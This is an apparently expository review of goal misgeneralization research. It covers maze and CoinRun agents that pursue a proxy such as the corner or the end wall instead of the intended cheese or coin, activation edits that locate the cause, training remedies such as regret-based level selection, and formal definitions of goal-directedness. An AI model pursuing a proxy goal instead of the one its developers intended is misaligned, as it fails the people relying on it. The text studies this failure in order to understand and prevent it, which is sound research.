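Like real cheese, a high value in channel 55 attracts the mouse less when it is far from the corner. This suggests that the edit works through the same later computations as real cheese, and that those computations give distant cheese less weight. It doesn't show whether the channel holds something like a belief about the cheese or a motive to reach it.

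The edit might create a new attractor, but the path scores don't show whether the mouse stays at the target. At an empty target, as in the empty corner, the mouse stays only if the policy keeps it there. Recording the edited policy's action probabilities at the target and its neighbours would show whether it does. If the mouse does stay, a maze that had two attractors now has three, with a second boundary between them.

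### Drawing the mouse into the corner

The mouse sometimes stops short of the top-right corner, as it does in seed 0. The researchers noticed that it was more likely to reach the corner when the maze had an open path to the extreme top right of the image. So Turner built a top-right vector by opening such a path in a copy of the maze, without moving the cheese or the mouse, and subtracting the original maze's activations from the copy's.

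Adding this vector in seed 0 sent the mouse to the real corner instead of its usual stopping place far below. The mouse now went up the right-hand column, where it had gone down before. In a loop-free maze, reversing the mouse's preferred direction in just one corridor can remove an attractor. All the squares that used to lead there then lead to the attractor at the other end of the corridor.

Across 100 mazes, adding the vector increased the probability of moving towards the corner at the decision square, so the edit can also shift the mouse's choice between the corner and the cheese. Adding this vector while subtracting the cheese vector made the mouse both ignore the cheese and go further into the corner.

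The top-right vector transfers between mazes, but not always in the expected way. The vector from seed 0 worked in seed 2. In seed 28, it made the mouse go up and then right, without quite reaching the corner. A vector from seed 1, a 3×3 maze, drew the mouse towards the centre of the much larger maze in seed 60. Small mazes sit in the middle of the padded image, so this vector may have marked a position in the image rather than the corner of the current maze.

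The vector's strength matters less than one might expect. In seed 0, adding half the vector had a minor effect, and the mouse could still navigate with five or ten times the vector added. At twenty times, the mouse tended to go down or left regardless of the maze.

None of this measures how strongly the mouse tends to stay in the corner. Trim and Grayston give one example from an unedited network. They drew a maze with the cheese at the bottom left and the mouse in the top-right corner. The mouse had a probability of about 0.51 of moving down and below 0.1 of moving left, towards the cheese. If the way down was open, the mouse would leave the corner square within about two steps on average. But it might keep coming back, so the metastable place could be a small region around the corner rather than the corner itself.

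### Edits that work in only one direction

Subtracting the cheese vector had a large effect on the 5×5 mouse, but adding it had almost none. Adding the top-right vector attracted the mouse to the corner, but subtracting it did not make the mouse any less likely to go there.

This shows that reversing a vector does not produce an equal and opposite effect. Applying the cheese vector in one direction lowered the probability of taking the cheese branch from 0.81 to 0.03, a shift of about 4.9 in log-odds. An equal shift upwards would have raised the probability to 0.998, but applying the vector in the other direction barely changed it, even though there was room for it to rise, especially in mazes where the mouse normally ignores the cheese.

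The results also count against the idea that the mouse goes to the corner because it mistakes the corner for the cheese's location. When the vector removed the cheese signal, the mouse still usually went towards the top right, so its tendency to go that way does not depend on the signal.

One explanation fits both one-way effects. Subtracting the cheese vector gives the later layers activations like those from a maze without cheese, and adding the top-right vector gives them activations like those from a maze with an open path to the extreme corner. Both kinds of maze exist, and the network can handle them. The opposite edits, adding the cheese vector and subtracting the top-right vector, produce activations that don't correspond to any maze, because a maze can't have two pieces of cheese in one place or lose a path that is already closed. The later layers may not respond to these changes.

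Some of the evidence fits this explanation less well. The mouse responds to a value of +5.5 in channel 55, which is far beyond anything that real cheese produces there. Turner also found that adding the cheese vector makes the 6×6 mouse more inclined to seek the cheese in seed 0. The failure of addition may therefore be specific to the 5×5 network.

Subtraction is more consistent across networks. Turner tried it on the networks trained with other cheese regions and reports that it works for essentially all those in which the mouse goes out of its way for cheese. The result was ambiguous for the 2×2 network, where the mouse rarely does so, and less clean for the 14×14 network. The test does not apply to the 1×1 network, where the mouse never does so.

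### Tracing the mistake towards the output

The channels that track the cheese are about halfway through the network. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* instead examines the last convolutional layer of the same 5×5 network, just before the layers that produce the action.

The study compares two mazes that differ by a single wall. In one, the mouse must go up to reach the cheese, and in the other it must go right. The activations of channel 121 in the last convolutional layer added up to 36.7 in the first maze and 1.9 in the second. Across random mazes with cheese in the training region, a total above 30 meant that the path to the cheese almost certainly led up. Channel 73 had the same relationship with moving right.

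With cheese outside the training region, these channels still predicted the mouse's move but no longer reliably indicated where the cheese was. At decision squares in 25×25 mazes where the total for channel 73 was above 30, the mouse went right in 98% of cases, whether the cheese was inside or outside the training region. When the cheese was inside, going right led to it every time. When it was outside, it was to the right in only 33% of cases, and in the rest going right led towards the corner.

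To test whether channel 121 affects the mouse, the study set all its activations to zero in 1,000 mazes of 15×15 squares with the cheese in the bottom-right corner. Going up is rarely useful there. The mouse found the cheese in 52% of the mazes, up from 40% before the edit. It newly succeeded in 15.7% and newly failed in 3.5%. Chance alone would make gains and losses about equally common, so the channel pushes the mouse upwards.

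This is not a general repair, because the edit makes the mouse less inclined to go up, which helps when the cheese is in the bottom-right corner but could make it worse at reaching cheese in the top left. Where the mouse goes also depends on more than a few channels. Zeroing 16 of the channels that seemed most important for one maze changed many of the arrows in its vector field, but the mouse still went to the cheese.

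The study proposes that many components each push for a particular move, some along the path to the cheese and others along the path to the corner. The final layers add up these pushes, and the stronger total determines the move. These layers treat a strong "go right" signal the same way inside and outside the training conditions, so on this account the mistake begins earlier in the network. The open question is why the signal appears when only the corner is to the right.

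Together with the edits by Mini and colleagues, this narrows down where the mistake could arise. Halfway through the network, several channels mark the cheese's location even when it is far from the training region. By the last convolutional layer, the strongest signals often point along the path to the corner. So the network probably detects distant cheese but, somewhere between those layers, gives its location too little weight relative to the corner. Repeating the resampling test at each layer in between would show where the cheese's location stops affecting the mouse's choice.

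## How the training levels determine where a policy settles

The 1×1 maze network trained only on mazes with the cheese in the top-right corner. In those mazes, "go to the corner" and "go to the cheese" require the same moves from every square, because a maze without loops has only one direct path from each square to the corner. The two rules therefore earn the same reward, so reward cannot favour either of them.

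*Goal Misgeneralization* attributes the outcome in such cases to inductive bias and chance. An inductive bias is a tendency of a network and its training method to reach some solutions more often than others that fit the training data equally well. One source of chance is the random initial values of the network's parameters.

### When a few exceptions are not enough

Adding a few mazes with the cheese outside the corner makes the two rules earn different amounts of reward, but the difference can be tiny. Abdel Sadek and colleagues analyse this by classifying levels. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is best at reaching the corner is also best at reaching the cheese. In a distinguishing level, some policy that is best at reaching the corner falls short of the maximum cheese reward by more than $C$.

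Suppose a share $\alpha$ of the training levels are distinguishing, and each level gives a reward of at most 1. A policy that goes to the corner in those levels and plays all the others perfectly has an average reward at most $\alpha$ below the best possible. Training is never perfect, so suppose it can stop at any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best average reward. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, it can stop at the corner-seeking policy. If a share $\beta$ of the levels that policy later faces are distinguishing, its average reward on them all can fall short of the best possible by more than $\beta C$.

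In CoinRun, the standard agent gets about 59% of misplaced coins anyway. If 2% of the training levels had misplaced coins, an agent that behaved like this would lose at most about 0.8% of the total reward.

*Goal Misgeneralization* gives an example from a different game, where an agent gains a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it. Shields protect the agent but earn nothing. Some agents trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step test episodes, they kept collecting shields after destroying the monsters. They had eaten some apples in training, so they had evidence that apples earn reward and shields don't, but overvaluing shields lost them little reward in 25 steps. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step ones.

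The theorem only shows that a policy can misgeneralize under these conditions. How likely it is to do so depends on the inductive biases.

### Why the simpler rule might win

A proxy is a goal that correlates with the intended one in training, such as reaching the corner. Langosco and colleagues expect networks to learn a proxy when it depends on simpler features than the intended goal or gives more frequent feedback.

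A network can reach the end of a CoinRun level without detecting the coin, and the corner of a maze without detecting the cheese. The networks that Cobbe's group trained on blank images collected about half of CoinRun's coins, so a network can get a lot of reward by going right before it has learned to see anything. This indirectly supports the explanation from simple features. Langosco's group say that going right appears easier to learn than going to the coin, but they don't measure the difference. To measure it, one could train one network with reward only at the end of the level and another with reward only for randomly placed coins, then compare how long each takes to learn.

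The simplest way for a policy to go right would be a constant action bias, in which the last layer adds a fixed amount to the scores of rightward actions, whatever the image. Such a bias could explain why the runner kept going through the permeable wall in all 114 cases, but so could a response to something in the image, such as the ground ahead. Giving the trained policy blank images would help separate these explanations.

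A constant bias toward moving up and right cannot explain the behaviour in Maze. A mouse with that bias would stop in the first dead end with walls above and to the right, but the 1×1 mouse reaches the corner through routes that go left or down.

The evidence about denser feedback comes from a third game, Keys and Chests, where each key opens one chest and the agent earns reward only for opening chests. Langosco's group trained an agent on levels with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it on levels with twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. It sometimes spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the inventory display at the top right of the screen.

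Langosco's group suggest that the agent learned to collect keys partly because collecting keys gives more frequent feedback than opening chests. But in training, an agent that used every key would have opened as many chests as it collected keys, so the keys came earlier than the reward but no more often. Frequency can't explain the maze result either, because the mouse reaches both the corner and the cheese once per episode. The idea fits CoinRun better, since the agent can move right at almost every step.

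### Colour, shape and the random seed

In the experiment with the yellow line, the network chose the yellow gem over the red line in 89% of runs, so it seemed to have learned the line's colour rather than its shape.

However, *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) found that the network often could not see the line. Shrinking the picture to 64×64 pixels made the line vanish in about half of a sample of 100 levels, and the gem in about a fifth. If the objects vanish independently, a mouse with no preference for yellow that goes to the only visible object, and chooses at random when both or neither are visible, would reach the gem about 65% of the time. A mouse that always chose the gem when both were visible would reach it about 85% of the time. The missing lines therefore weaken the original result but probably don't explain all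 of it.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek then built a simpler maze, always 5×5 and without dead ends. Its objects had pure colours and stayed visible. They trained more than 1,000 networks in it. Networks in the same group differed only in the random seed, which set their initial parameters and training levels. Each network played 1,000 test levels. A mouse on its way to one object steps on the other by accident about 20% of the time, so choosing an object in 80% of runs counts as a complete preference.

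Of 100 networks trained to reach a yellow line, most went to a yellow gem when the alternative was a red line, though several showed no preference. When the alternative was a green line, many of the same networks went to the line and others went to the gem.

The likely reason is that a computer image stores red, green and blue separately, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. A network can detect a yellow line from its red part, its green part or both, and training rewards all three equally. On black backgrounds, the networks split about evenly between a red line and a green one. This choice accounted for 56% of the variation in how often they chose a yellow gem over a red line. Much of the apparent preference for colour over shape therefore comes from which colour channel each network uses.

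This explanation is incomplete. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 networks to reach a red line, which was visible in only one channel. The networks still split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem, and the researchers don't know why.

Two networks with the same kind of training can therefore settle at different objects in the same test level, and some outcomes are rare. Only one of 512 networks trained to reach a white line strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. The experiments on location used far fewer networks. Langosco's group report consistent behaviour across seeds, but ten training runs would have a 98% chance of missing an outcome that occurs once in 500 runs.

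### What the 5×5 network had to learn

The 1×1 network never encountered an empty corner in training, so if the mouse stays in one, the network is extrapolating. The 5×5 network, however, was often trained with the mouse in or near the corner and the cheese a few squares away.

Turner argues that "go to the top-right region" is therefore not a complete rule for earning reward in the 5×5 levels, because the mouse must still find the cheese once it gets there.

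The layout of the mazes supports his view. In any maze larger than 5×5, the top-right region contains nine rooms and four to eight openings, so it has 13 to 17 free squares. The cheese is in the corner in only 6% to 8% of these mazes. A mouse that goes straight to the corner crosses at least five squares of the region, so it runs into the cheese at least 29% of the time but often misses it. If it then wandered until it found the cheese, every extra 100 steps would reduce the reward by about 10%. Training therefore rewards the network for responding to the cheese.

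Turner also argues that reward doesn't take absolute priority over inductive bias, because the 5×5 mouse doesn't always go to the cheese. But going towards the top right until the cheese is close, and then going to the cheese, earns just as much reward in most training mazes as always going to the cheese. A network that followed this rule would ignore distant cheese without having lost any reward in training. The real 5×5 mouse fits neither rule exactly, since it reaches distant cheese in most mazes but not all.

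### Enlarging the cheese region

Langosco and colleagues trained maze networks with cheese regions from 1 to 16 squares wide and tested them with the cheese anywhere in the maze. (Mini's group describes networks only up to 15.) Networks trained with larger regions did better, but they still relied on location until the region was quite large. Even the 15×15 network was less likely to reach cheese far from the corner.

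These regions also varied the training because mazes differ in size. Maze widths are odd numbers from 3 to 25, all equally likely. A small maze fits entirely inside a large region, so the cheese could be anywhere in that maze.

| Cheese region | Maze widths that fit inside it | Share of training levels |
|---|---|---:|
| 1×1 and 2×2 | None | 0% |
| 3×3 and 4×4 | 3 | 8% |
| 5×5 and 6×6 | 3 and 5 | 17% |
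| 9×9 and 10×10 | 3 to 9 | 33% |
| 15×15 and 16×16 | 3 to 15 | 58% |

The 1×1 and 2×2 networks do not pursue distant cheese, possibly because ignoring the cheese until they reached the corner lost them almost no reward in training. The top-right 2×2 squares contain only the corner and one or both of the squares next to it, so a mouse that goes to the corner either touches the cheese on the way, finds it there or ends up one step away from it. From 3×3 upwards, training includes whole mazes where the cheese can be far from the corner relative to the maze's size.

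If the 5×5 network learned to respond to cheese from small mazes, a network trained with the same region but only on large mazes should respond less to distant cheese. Mini and colleagues studied networks that Langosco's group had already trained, so their results can't be used to test this prediction.

### Moving the coin in training

Langosco's group varied the share of CoinRun training levels with randomly placed coins, then tested each agent on levels where the coin was always placed randomly. Random placement in 2% of training levels "greatly improved" the results, and raising that share improved them further.

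Two percent of the usual 100,000 levels is 2,000 levels. This small share may be enough because training on the other 98% does not discourage the agent from responding to coins. In those levels, the coin is beside the end wall, so going to the coin and going right lead to the same place, and what the agent learns from the unusual levels does not reduce its reward.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues say this experiment shows that 2% prevents goal misgeneralization. That is stronger than the original claim. Results improved further at higher percentages, so some failures remained at 2%. They also note that Langosco's group did not try smaller percentages.

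*Goal Misgeneralization* varied how far from the end the coin could be, instead of how often it moved. The replication used a different learning algorithm, a network with memory, and about 100 million training levels, 1,000 times as many as Langosco's group used. When the coin was always at the end in training, the agents earned almost the same reward in tests whether or not the coin was visible, so even that many levels had not taught them to go to the coin.

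Agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level, however, learned to reach coins throughout the level. These results are averages over ten training runs, with 1,000 test episodes for each. The coin was 80%, 90% or 100% of the way along, so it was short of the end in about two-thirds of the training levels. In the experiment by Langosco's group, by contrast, misplaced coins were rare but could be anywhere in the level.

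The same approach was much less effective in Maze, where even a region 15 squares wide left the network partly dependent on location. The difference may come from how the images are framed. The CoinRun image follows the runner, so a coin just ahead looks much the same halfway through the level as near the end. The maze image stays fixed, so cheese at the bottom left of a large maze appears in a part of the image where it never appeared during training. Training a maze network on images centred on the mouse would test this explanation.

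### Whether the old resting place disappears

A policy can score better from the usual start even if the old attractor remains. Fewer mice may reach the corner, but any that do may still stay there. To find out, a researcher would have to place the mouse in the empty corner and see whether it leaves for the cheese.

Enlarging the region from 1×1 to 5×5 shrank the corner's basin, but the 5×5 network's vector fields show that the corner is still an attractor in at least some mazes, such as seed 59,195. The published success rates cannot show whether the largest regions removed this attractor.

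A CoinRun agent that has learned to collect every coin it sees may still go right when it sees none, because that is how it finds coins in training. If so, it would end up at the end wall in a level with no coin, as the standard agent does.

When a level has a coin, it matters what the agent does after passing it. Training with coins slightly before the end of the level can reward the agent for turning back, since a coin it has just jumped over may still be within reach. But neither experiment reports what agents do when they start at the wall with a coin behind them.

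### Guessing the intended reward from new levels

Armstrong and colleagues retrained their CoinRun agent without telling it when it had earned a reward in the new levels. Their method, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), works in these steps:

1. The agent trains on ordinary levels, and the algorithm learns which situations earn reward there.
2. The agent explores 50 levels with misplaced coins, mostly moving right, and saves the images from the first 50 steps of each.
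3. The algorithm compares these images with the earlier ones and produces two candidate rewards that both fit the ordinary levels. One corresponds to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.
4. A person looks at an example of what each candidate rewards and chooses the correct one.
5. The agent trains for another 100,000 steps on levels with misplaced coins, using the chosen candidate as its reward.

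*Goal Misgeneralization* proposes a similar approach, in which a system keeps several functions that fit the training data and asks a person when the functions' outputs differ.

In 50,000 test levels, the retrained agent got the coin 71.70% of the time, about 13 percentage points more often than the standard agent. A version without the human choice, which maximized the average of the two candidate rewards, got it 65.42% of the time.

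In one level, the retrained agent left the end wall and went back for the coin. But it missed the coin in 28% of levels, and Armstrong's group do not report how many of those runs ended in death, how many at an obstacle and how many at the wall. It is therefore unclear whether the agent still stays at the wall in other levels.

In the version that averages the rewards, the agent can still gain by going to the wall. Touching the coin ends the episode, so to collect both rewards, the agent should go to the wall first and then, if it can do so safely, return for the coin instead of settling at the wall. The coin rate alone does not show whether the agent behaves this way.

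Outside researchers would struggle to check ACE because it is proprietary and the paper does not explain how it finds the candidate rewards. Two of the paper's five authors, including the lead author, list the company Aligned AI as their affiliation. ACE also depends on levels where the coin and the wall are apart, though the agent needs no reward information from those levels.

### Choosing training levels by regret

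If distinguishing levels are rare, a training program can search for them and use them more often. Abdel Sadek and colleagues do this with regret, which is the best average reward possible in a level minus the average reward the current policy earns there. A mouse that goes to the corner instead of the cheese has high regret in levels where the two are far apart, so a program that favours high regret will choose those levels. The researchers don't need to know in advance which wrong goal the mouse has learned.

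The program should not choose levels by lowest reward alone, because some of those levels may be impossible to solve. An impossible level has zero regret, since no policy could do better on it.

The ideal version minimizes the policy's highest regret across all levels. If the policy observes the whole level, some policy has zero regret in every level. Any policy whose highest regret is within $\varepsilon$ of this minimum therefore has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every level, however rare that level was in the original training set.

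For example, suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.05 and the best policy earns 0.9 in a maze. The trained policy must earn at least 0.85 there, but a mouse that settled in the empty corner would earn nothing. The guarantee therefore means that the mouse can't reliably end up in the empty corner from its usual start. The corner could still be an attractor for a mouse placed in a part of the maze it would not normally visit.

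Abdel Sadek's group compared ordinary training with two regret-based methods in three simple maze games. One method stores high-regret levels and trains on them repeatedly. The other also makes small random changes to those levels. For each method, the researchers either estimated regret from the best score the agent had achieved in a level or used a program that calculated the best possible score exactly. They varied the share of distinguishing levels and tested each policy on 256 such levels.

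In the game where the cheese is usually in the corner, ordinary training misgeneralized unless at least about 10% of levels were distinguishing. All the regret-based methods succeeded at 1%, and some at lower shares. With exact regret, the method that changes levels did very well in all three games, even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

Ordinary training needed only about 1% in another game, where a dish marked the cheese's usual location. These thresholds depend on the game and the network, so the 10% figure is consistent with the large improvement Langosco's group found at 2% in CoinRun.

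Regret can be hard to estimate. In a version of Keys and Chests, the agent rarely scored high by luck in the distinguishing levels, so its best score so far was a poor estimate of the highest possible score. The method that changes levels did worse than ordinary training when it used this estimate to calculate regret.

A program that only replays levels cannot find distinguishing levels if the training set contains none, as in the original CoinRun, where the coin is always at the end. The method that changes levels can still work, but only if it can move the cheese or coin away from its usual place. A designer who knows that the coin's position matters could move it in more levels by hand, so regret is most useful when nobody knows which feature to vary.

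Where the maps of cheese positions from this work still contain failures, the wrong behaviour is less common but has not disappeared. Even where the mouse succeeds for every cheese position, the maps do not show whether it would leave the empty corner if placed there. Regret-based training discourages staying in the corner only if the mouse sometimes reaches it during training, because a corner it never visits does not affect its score.

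## Whether settling somewhere shows that a policy has a goal

Langosco's group describe the mouse that heads for the top-right corner as optimizing a reward other than the intended one (the single-reward reading). Turner and his colleagues describe a network with several goals, each active in some situations (the several-goals reading). Under Flint's definition, the mouse and the maze together are one optimizing system, which leaves open what happens inside the network (the whole-system reading).

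None of them requires the network to plan. Langosco and colleagues state that their experiments don't show a network that has learned to run its own optimization process, and that goal misgeneralization can occur without one.

### One reward, different from the intended one

The best argument for the single-reward reading is that a short description, "it heads for the top-right corner", predicts most of the 1×1 mouse's moves. A list of its responses to every arrangement of walls would be enormous. The mouse reaches the corner even in mazes it has never seen, going left or down where the walls require it.

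*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns this kind of comparison into a calculation. Describing a system as a "device" means specifying its response to each input, and describing it as an "agent" means specifying what it optimizes. The paper illustrates the difference with examples from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Newton's laws explain both why a falling stone reaches the ground and why its path is a parabola, while "it wants to reach the ground" explains only the first. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. AlphaGo's policy network plays the board game Go well even without searching ahead, and "it wants to win" is a much simpler description than a list of its weights. The maze networks react to the current image and, like AlphaGo's policy network, have no built-in search.

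Langosco and colleagues base their formal definition of goal misgeneralization on this comparison. For a trajectory $\tau$, meaning the sequence of states and actions in one run, they define

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d).$$

The first sum adds up, over possible rewards $R$, the probability that an agent pursuing $R$ would produce the trajectory, multiplied by the prior weight $\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$. The second sum does the same for possible devices $d$. A policy misgeneralizes if it earns little reward in the test and $p_{\text{agt}}$ is larger than $p_{\text{dev}}$ on average over its trajectories. Such a policy is most likely to be pursuing the rewards with the largest terms in the first sum.

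The test of the definition used a 20×20 gridworld, where a player moves one square at a time. Each possible reward function gave 1 for being on one particular square. The agents usually took an optimal move towards their square but sometimes made errors. The devices had a fixed response to each thing that could be directly ahead (an empty square, a wall, the start or the goal), and they made the same kind of errors.

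| Type of trajectory | $-\log p_{\text{agt}}$ | $-\log p_{\text{dev}}$ | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Goal in its usual place, player reaches it | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, player goes to the old place | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Start moved, player gets lost | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goal moved, player reaches it | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

Lower numbers in the middle columns mean better predictions. The definition classifies the misgeneralizing player as an agent and the lost player as a device, as the researchers intended.

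But the researchers constructed these trajectories rather than taking them from trained networks. For the misgeneralizing ones, they drew the shortest path from a random square to the old goal. For the lost player, they chose random moves for 50 steps, and if the player crossed the original route, they made it follow that route to the goal. The test therefore shows that the definition sorts clear-cut examples correctly, but not how a trained mouse or runner would score.

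The lost player is also less clearly a device than the 0.0674 figure suggests. Guessing uniformly among four moves, 50 times, gives a score of 50 × ln 4, or 69.3, and the device description scored 69. It was therefore hardly better than guessing, and it was favored because the agent description was slightly worse.

This kind of test would probably classify a runner that always moves right as a device. Suppose the runner goes straight to the right-hand wall of a board with 400 possible goal squares. Only one of those goals predicts every move, but a quarter of all devices go right when the square ahead is empty. If goals and devices have equal total prior weight, the device description is about 100 times as probable.

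A winding route favours the agent description. In Orseau and colleagues' version, a device's response depends on its last move and what is ahead. Each new combination reduces the share of devices that respond correctly by a factor of four, so with five combinations only one device in 1,024 fits, compared with one goal in 400. A device also can't reliably go up at one junction and right at another if the two look the same from where it stands. The 1×1 mouse would therefore probably count as an agent, but a runner on a flat course would not.

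These results depend on which devices the observer considers. The gridworld devices aren't given their location, whereas the maze network receives the whole maze. If the observer allows every computer program as a device and favours shorter ones, then describing an agent as a device takes at most a fixed amount of extra code, enough for a program that turns goals into moves. Orseau and colleagues therefore call their definition of agency relative. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and argues that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, because any behavioural measure depends on assumptions about what goals and agents are.

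Langosco et al. also acknowledge practical limits. It is hard to choose sensible prior weights for the possible rewards, and the sums quickly become too large to compute in complex environments.

### Why one maze cannot reveal the reward

Any sequence of choices maximizes some utility function. *Defining optimization*, a web page by a research group looking for a formal definition, lists this as one of the difficulties a good definition has to resolve. In a single maze, any greedy policy as a whole also maximizes some utility function.

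Suppose a greedy mouse has exactly two attractors, the cheese and the corner, and therefore one opening that it never crosses. Now imagine a player that values both places, discounts the future and can collect only one of the two rewards. We can choose the ratio of the two values so that the player switches destinations at exactly that opening. Since only one direct path leads from any square to each destination, the player makes the same moves as the mouse everywhere in the maze. Each additional attractor adds one boundary and one value to choose, so the same method works whenever every attractor is a single square.

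The single-reward reading is therefore informative only if one simple reward fits the policy's behavior across many mazes. "Reach the top-right corner" fits the 1×1 mouse fairly well. For the 5×5 mouse, the reward would have to make cheese less valuable when it is far from the corner and account for the places where the mouse unexpectedly stops.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) sets out strong assumptions under which experiments could, in principle, identify an agent's goal from behaviour. The observer must see everything and be able to design new environments, and the agent must maximize its utility optimally and generalize perfectly. Maze comes close to meeting the requirements for the observer. But the 5×5 mouse sometimes stops in places with no obvious value, which makes it doubtful that the mouse meets the requirements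 for the agent.

### Several goals, each active in some situations

The 5×5 mouse's choice between the cheese and the corner is partly predictable from a few distances. Mini and colleagues therefore argue that the network has at least two goals and that the situation determines which one it pursues. Turner's group call such goals "shards" and suggest that each is most active in situations like those in which it led to reward during training. For example, cheese should attract the mouse most strongly when it is close to both the mouse and the corner.

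The edits also support the view that the network has more than one goal. The mouse still headed for the top right after the cheese signal was removed, when a network with only one goal should have left it without a destination.

But a player with a single reward could also behave this way if that reward included both the cheese and the corner. Its choice would depend on the distances, and it would go to the corner if it no longer detected the cheese. Turner's group acknowledge that a simple utility function might explain their two strongest effects, those of the distance from the cheese to the corner and the path from the decision square to the cheese, but they doubt it would predict the mouse's choices well in detail.

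They also suspect that the mouse's priorities change as it moves through a maze, which would be inconsistent with any fixed utility function. The greedy policy's moves in one maze with only those two attractors could not show this, because some fixed pair of values always reproduces those moves. Showing it would require comparing mazes or examining the policy's exact probabilities.

After finding unexpected stopping places, such as the one in seed 0, the researchers concluded that the network's goals are richer than just reaching the cheese and the corner. But if every new stopping place can count as another goal, no stopping place could be evidence against the several-goals reading. To avoid this, researchers would need to identify each goal inside the network, independently of where the mouse stops. Mini and colleagues claim to have done this only for the goal of reaching the cheese.

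A reader objected that channel 55 in the maze policy might encode a belief about where the cheese is, rather than a motive to go there. Moving the cheese should change such a belief, and editing the belief would redirect the mouse without changing its goal.

Turner replied that he uses "motivation" as shorthand for the part of the computation that draws the mouse towards a place that moves with the cheese, if there is any. On this view, a motive must consist of simple operations that are not motives, and recording the cheese's location can be one of them. A colleague added that several channels record the location, but each seems to start a computation that makes the mouse more likely to pursue cheese under slightly different conditions. The reader accepted that motives consist of simpler parts but doubted that editing beliefs would reliably control a more capable system with complicated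 plans, and Turner agreed.

The disagreement may be impossible to settle in this network. We normally distinguish beliefs from motives because the same belief can serve different motives. A person who knows where the cheese is can fetch it or avoid it, but the mouse was trained only to fetch it. Editing channel 55 and recording the critic's value estimate would be a partial test, since the critic uses the same convolutional layers. If the estimate changed as it would if the cheese had really moved, the network would be using the channel's information for more than choosing moves. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* raises the same problem for research on network internals in general, where the conclusion depends on how the researcher interprets internal states.

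Another critic argued that the network is too weak to be evidence about whether more capable systems have several context-dependent goals. He expected that as performance improves, a single consistent goal would describe a system's behavior more accurately. He proposed testing this by training DreamerV3, a learning method that builds a model of its environment, on the same mazes. He gave a 50% chance that it would reach the cheese in more than 90% of test mazes and a 20% chance that it would do so in more than 99%.

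Turner replied that the network is strong enough for its task, because by the end of training it reached the cheese in almost every episode. He said he would be somewhat surprised by a result above 90% and very surprised by one above 99%. He also thought that this type of network, whatever its size, would struggle to represent an explicit search for a route. Another participant suggested that the training task's simplicity mattered more than the network's size, but agreed that small networks and simple tasks call for caution.

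The critic also predicted that modest changes to the training mazes would produce a mouse that almost always finds the cheese. Turner disagreed, since even the 15×15 mouse sometimes goes to the corner. Later results from Abdel Sadek's group partly support the critic, because changing the mix of training mazes greatly enlarged the area where their mice succeeded. But the group used different networks, and its results show only that training can remove the conflict between destinations, not how the 5×5 network handles it.

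### The policy and the level as an optimizing system

The whole-system reading avoids these disputes because it concerns only where the system goes. It also includes the walls, which affect where both players settle.

Flint's conditions are a small target set, a much larger basin and recovery from disturbances. The empty corner is a small target, one square out of as many as 337. The 1×1 mouse's basin includes thousands of different mazes, if we count the walls as part of the configuration. The 5×5 mouse meets this condition in some mazes but not in others, such as seed 0, where it settles elsewhere. Random sampling disturbs the mouse by occasionally sending it the wrong way, and the mouse usually recovers. We don't know how long it stays at the corner, or whether it would return if someone moved it away.

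The end wall also qualifies as a target in ordinary CoinRun levels. The target is one position on the course, with a small range of heights and jumping speeds, and runners reach it from the far end through many different obstacles. Moving the runner usually doesn't change where it ends up, but making the wall permeable does. Flint allows an optimizing system to be robust to some disturbances and not others, so the runner and a level with a solid wall can still form one.

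One critic called the condition about disturbances redundant, because a system that stays in the same basin after a disturbance ends up in the same place by definition. The critic is right if the configuration includes everything that the disturbance changes. If it includes only the runner's position and speed, making a wall permeable changes the system's rules rather than its state, so the condition adds a separate requirement.

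Another difficulty is that a mouse whose actions are sampled eventually leaves the corner. Flint suggests limiting the definition to a fixed period, because any isolated physical system runs down in the end. *Defining optimization* also suggests that optimization can be temporary. With a limit of 500 steps, the corner can qualify under the definition even though it is only metastable.

The most common objection is that the definition includes too much. A metal bar settles to an even temperature from almost any starting pattern of heat, and a ball rolls into a hole from anywhere on the surrounding slope. Flint accepts the ball as a weak optimizing system. *Defining optimization* also accepts that attractors count, but describes agents as the more interesting class. Meeting Flint's conditions is therefore not evidence that a policy has a goal in the everyday sense. Orseau's approach would exclude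 the ball for the same reason it excludes the falling stone, because physics predicts its path better than assuming it has a goal does.

Another critic argued that an agent must also learn, so that it can steer many kinds of environment without knowing in advance which one it is in. The maze policy handles mazes it has never seen, but it doesn't learn during a test.

The definition also doesn't specify how small a target set has to be. Flint has suggested comparing the target's size with the basin's. In the largest maze, if every square leads to the corner, the basin is 337 times as large as the target. If the target is instead the top-right 5×5 region, the ratio falls to between 20 and 26. In a 5×5 maze, that region is the entire maze, so the ratio is 1 and settling there is not evidence of a goal. Adding irrelevant variables that always settle at zero can also inflate the ratio, so the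 comparison is useful only if people agree on which variables to include.

Flint distinguishes stronger from weaker systems by the disturbances they can overcome. A barrier stops a rolling ball, but a robot with the goal of getting the ball into the hole can lift it over. The 1×1 mouse is somewhere between the ball and the robot. It can take a route that first leads away from the corner, which a ball could not do on its own, but it can't remove a wall.

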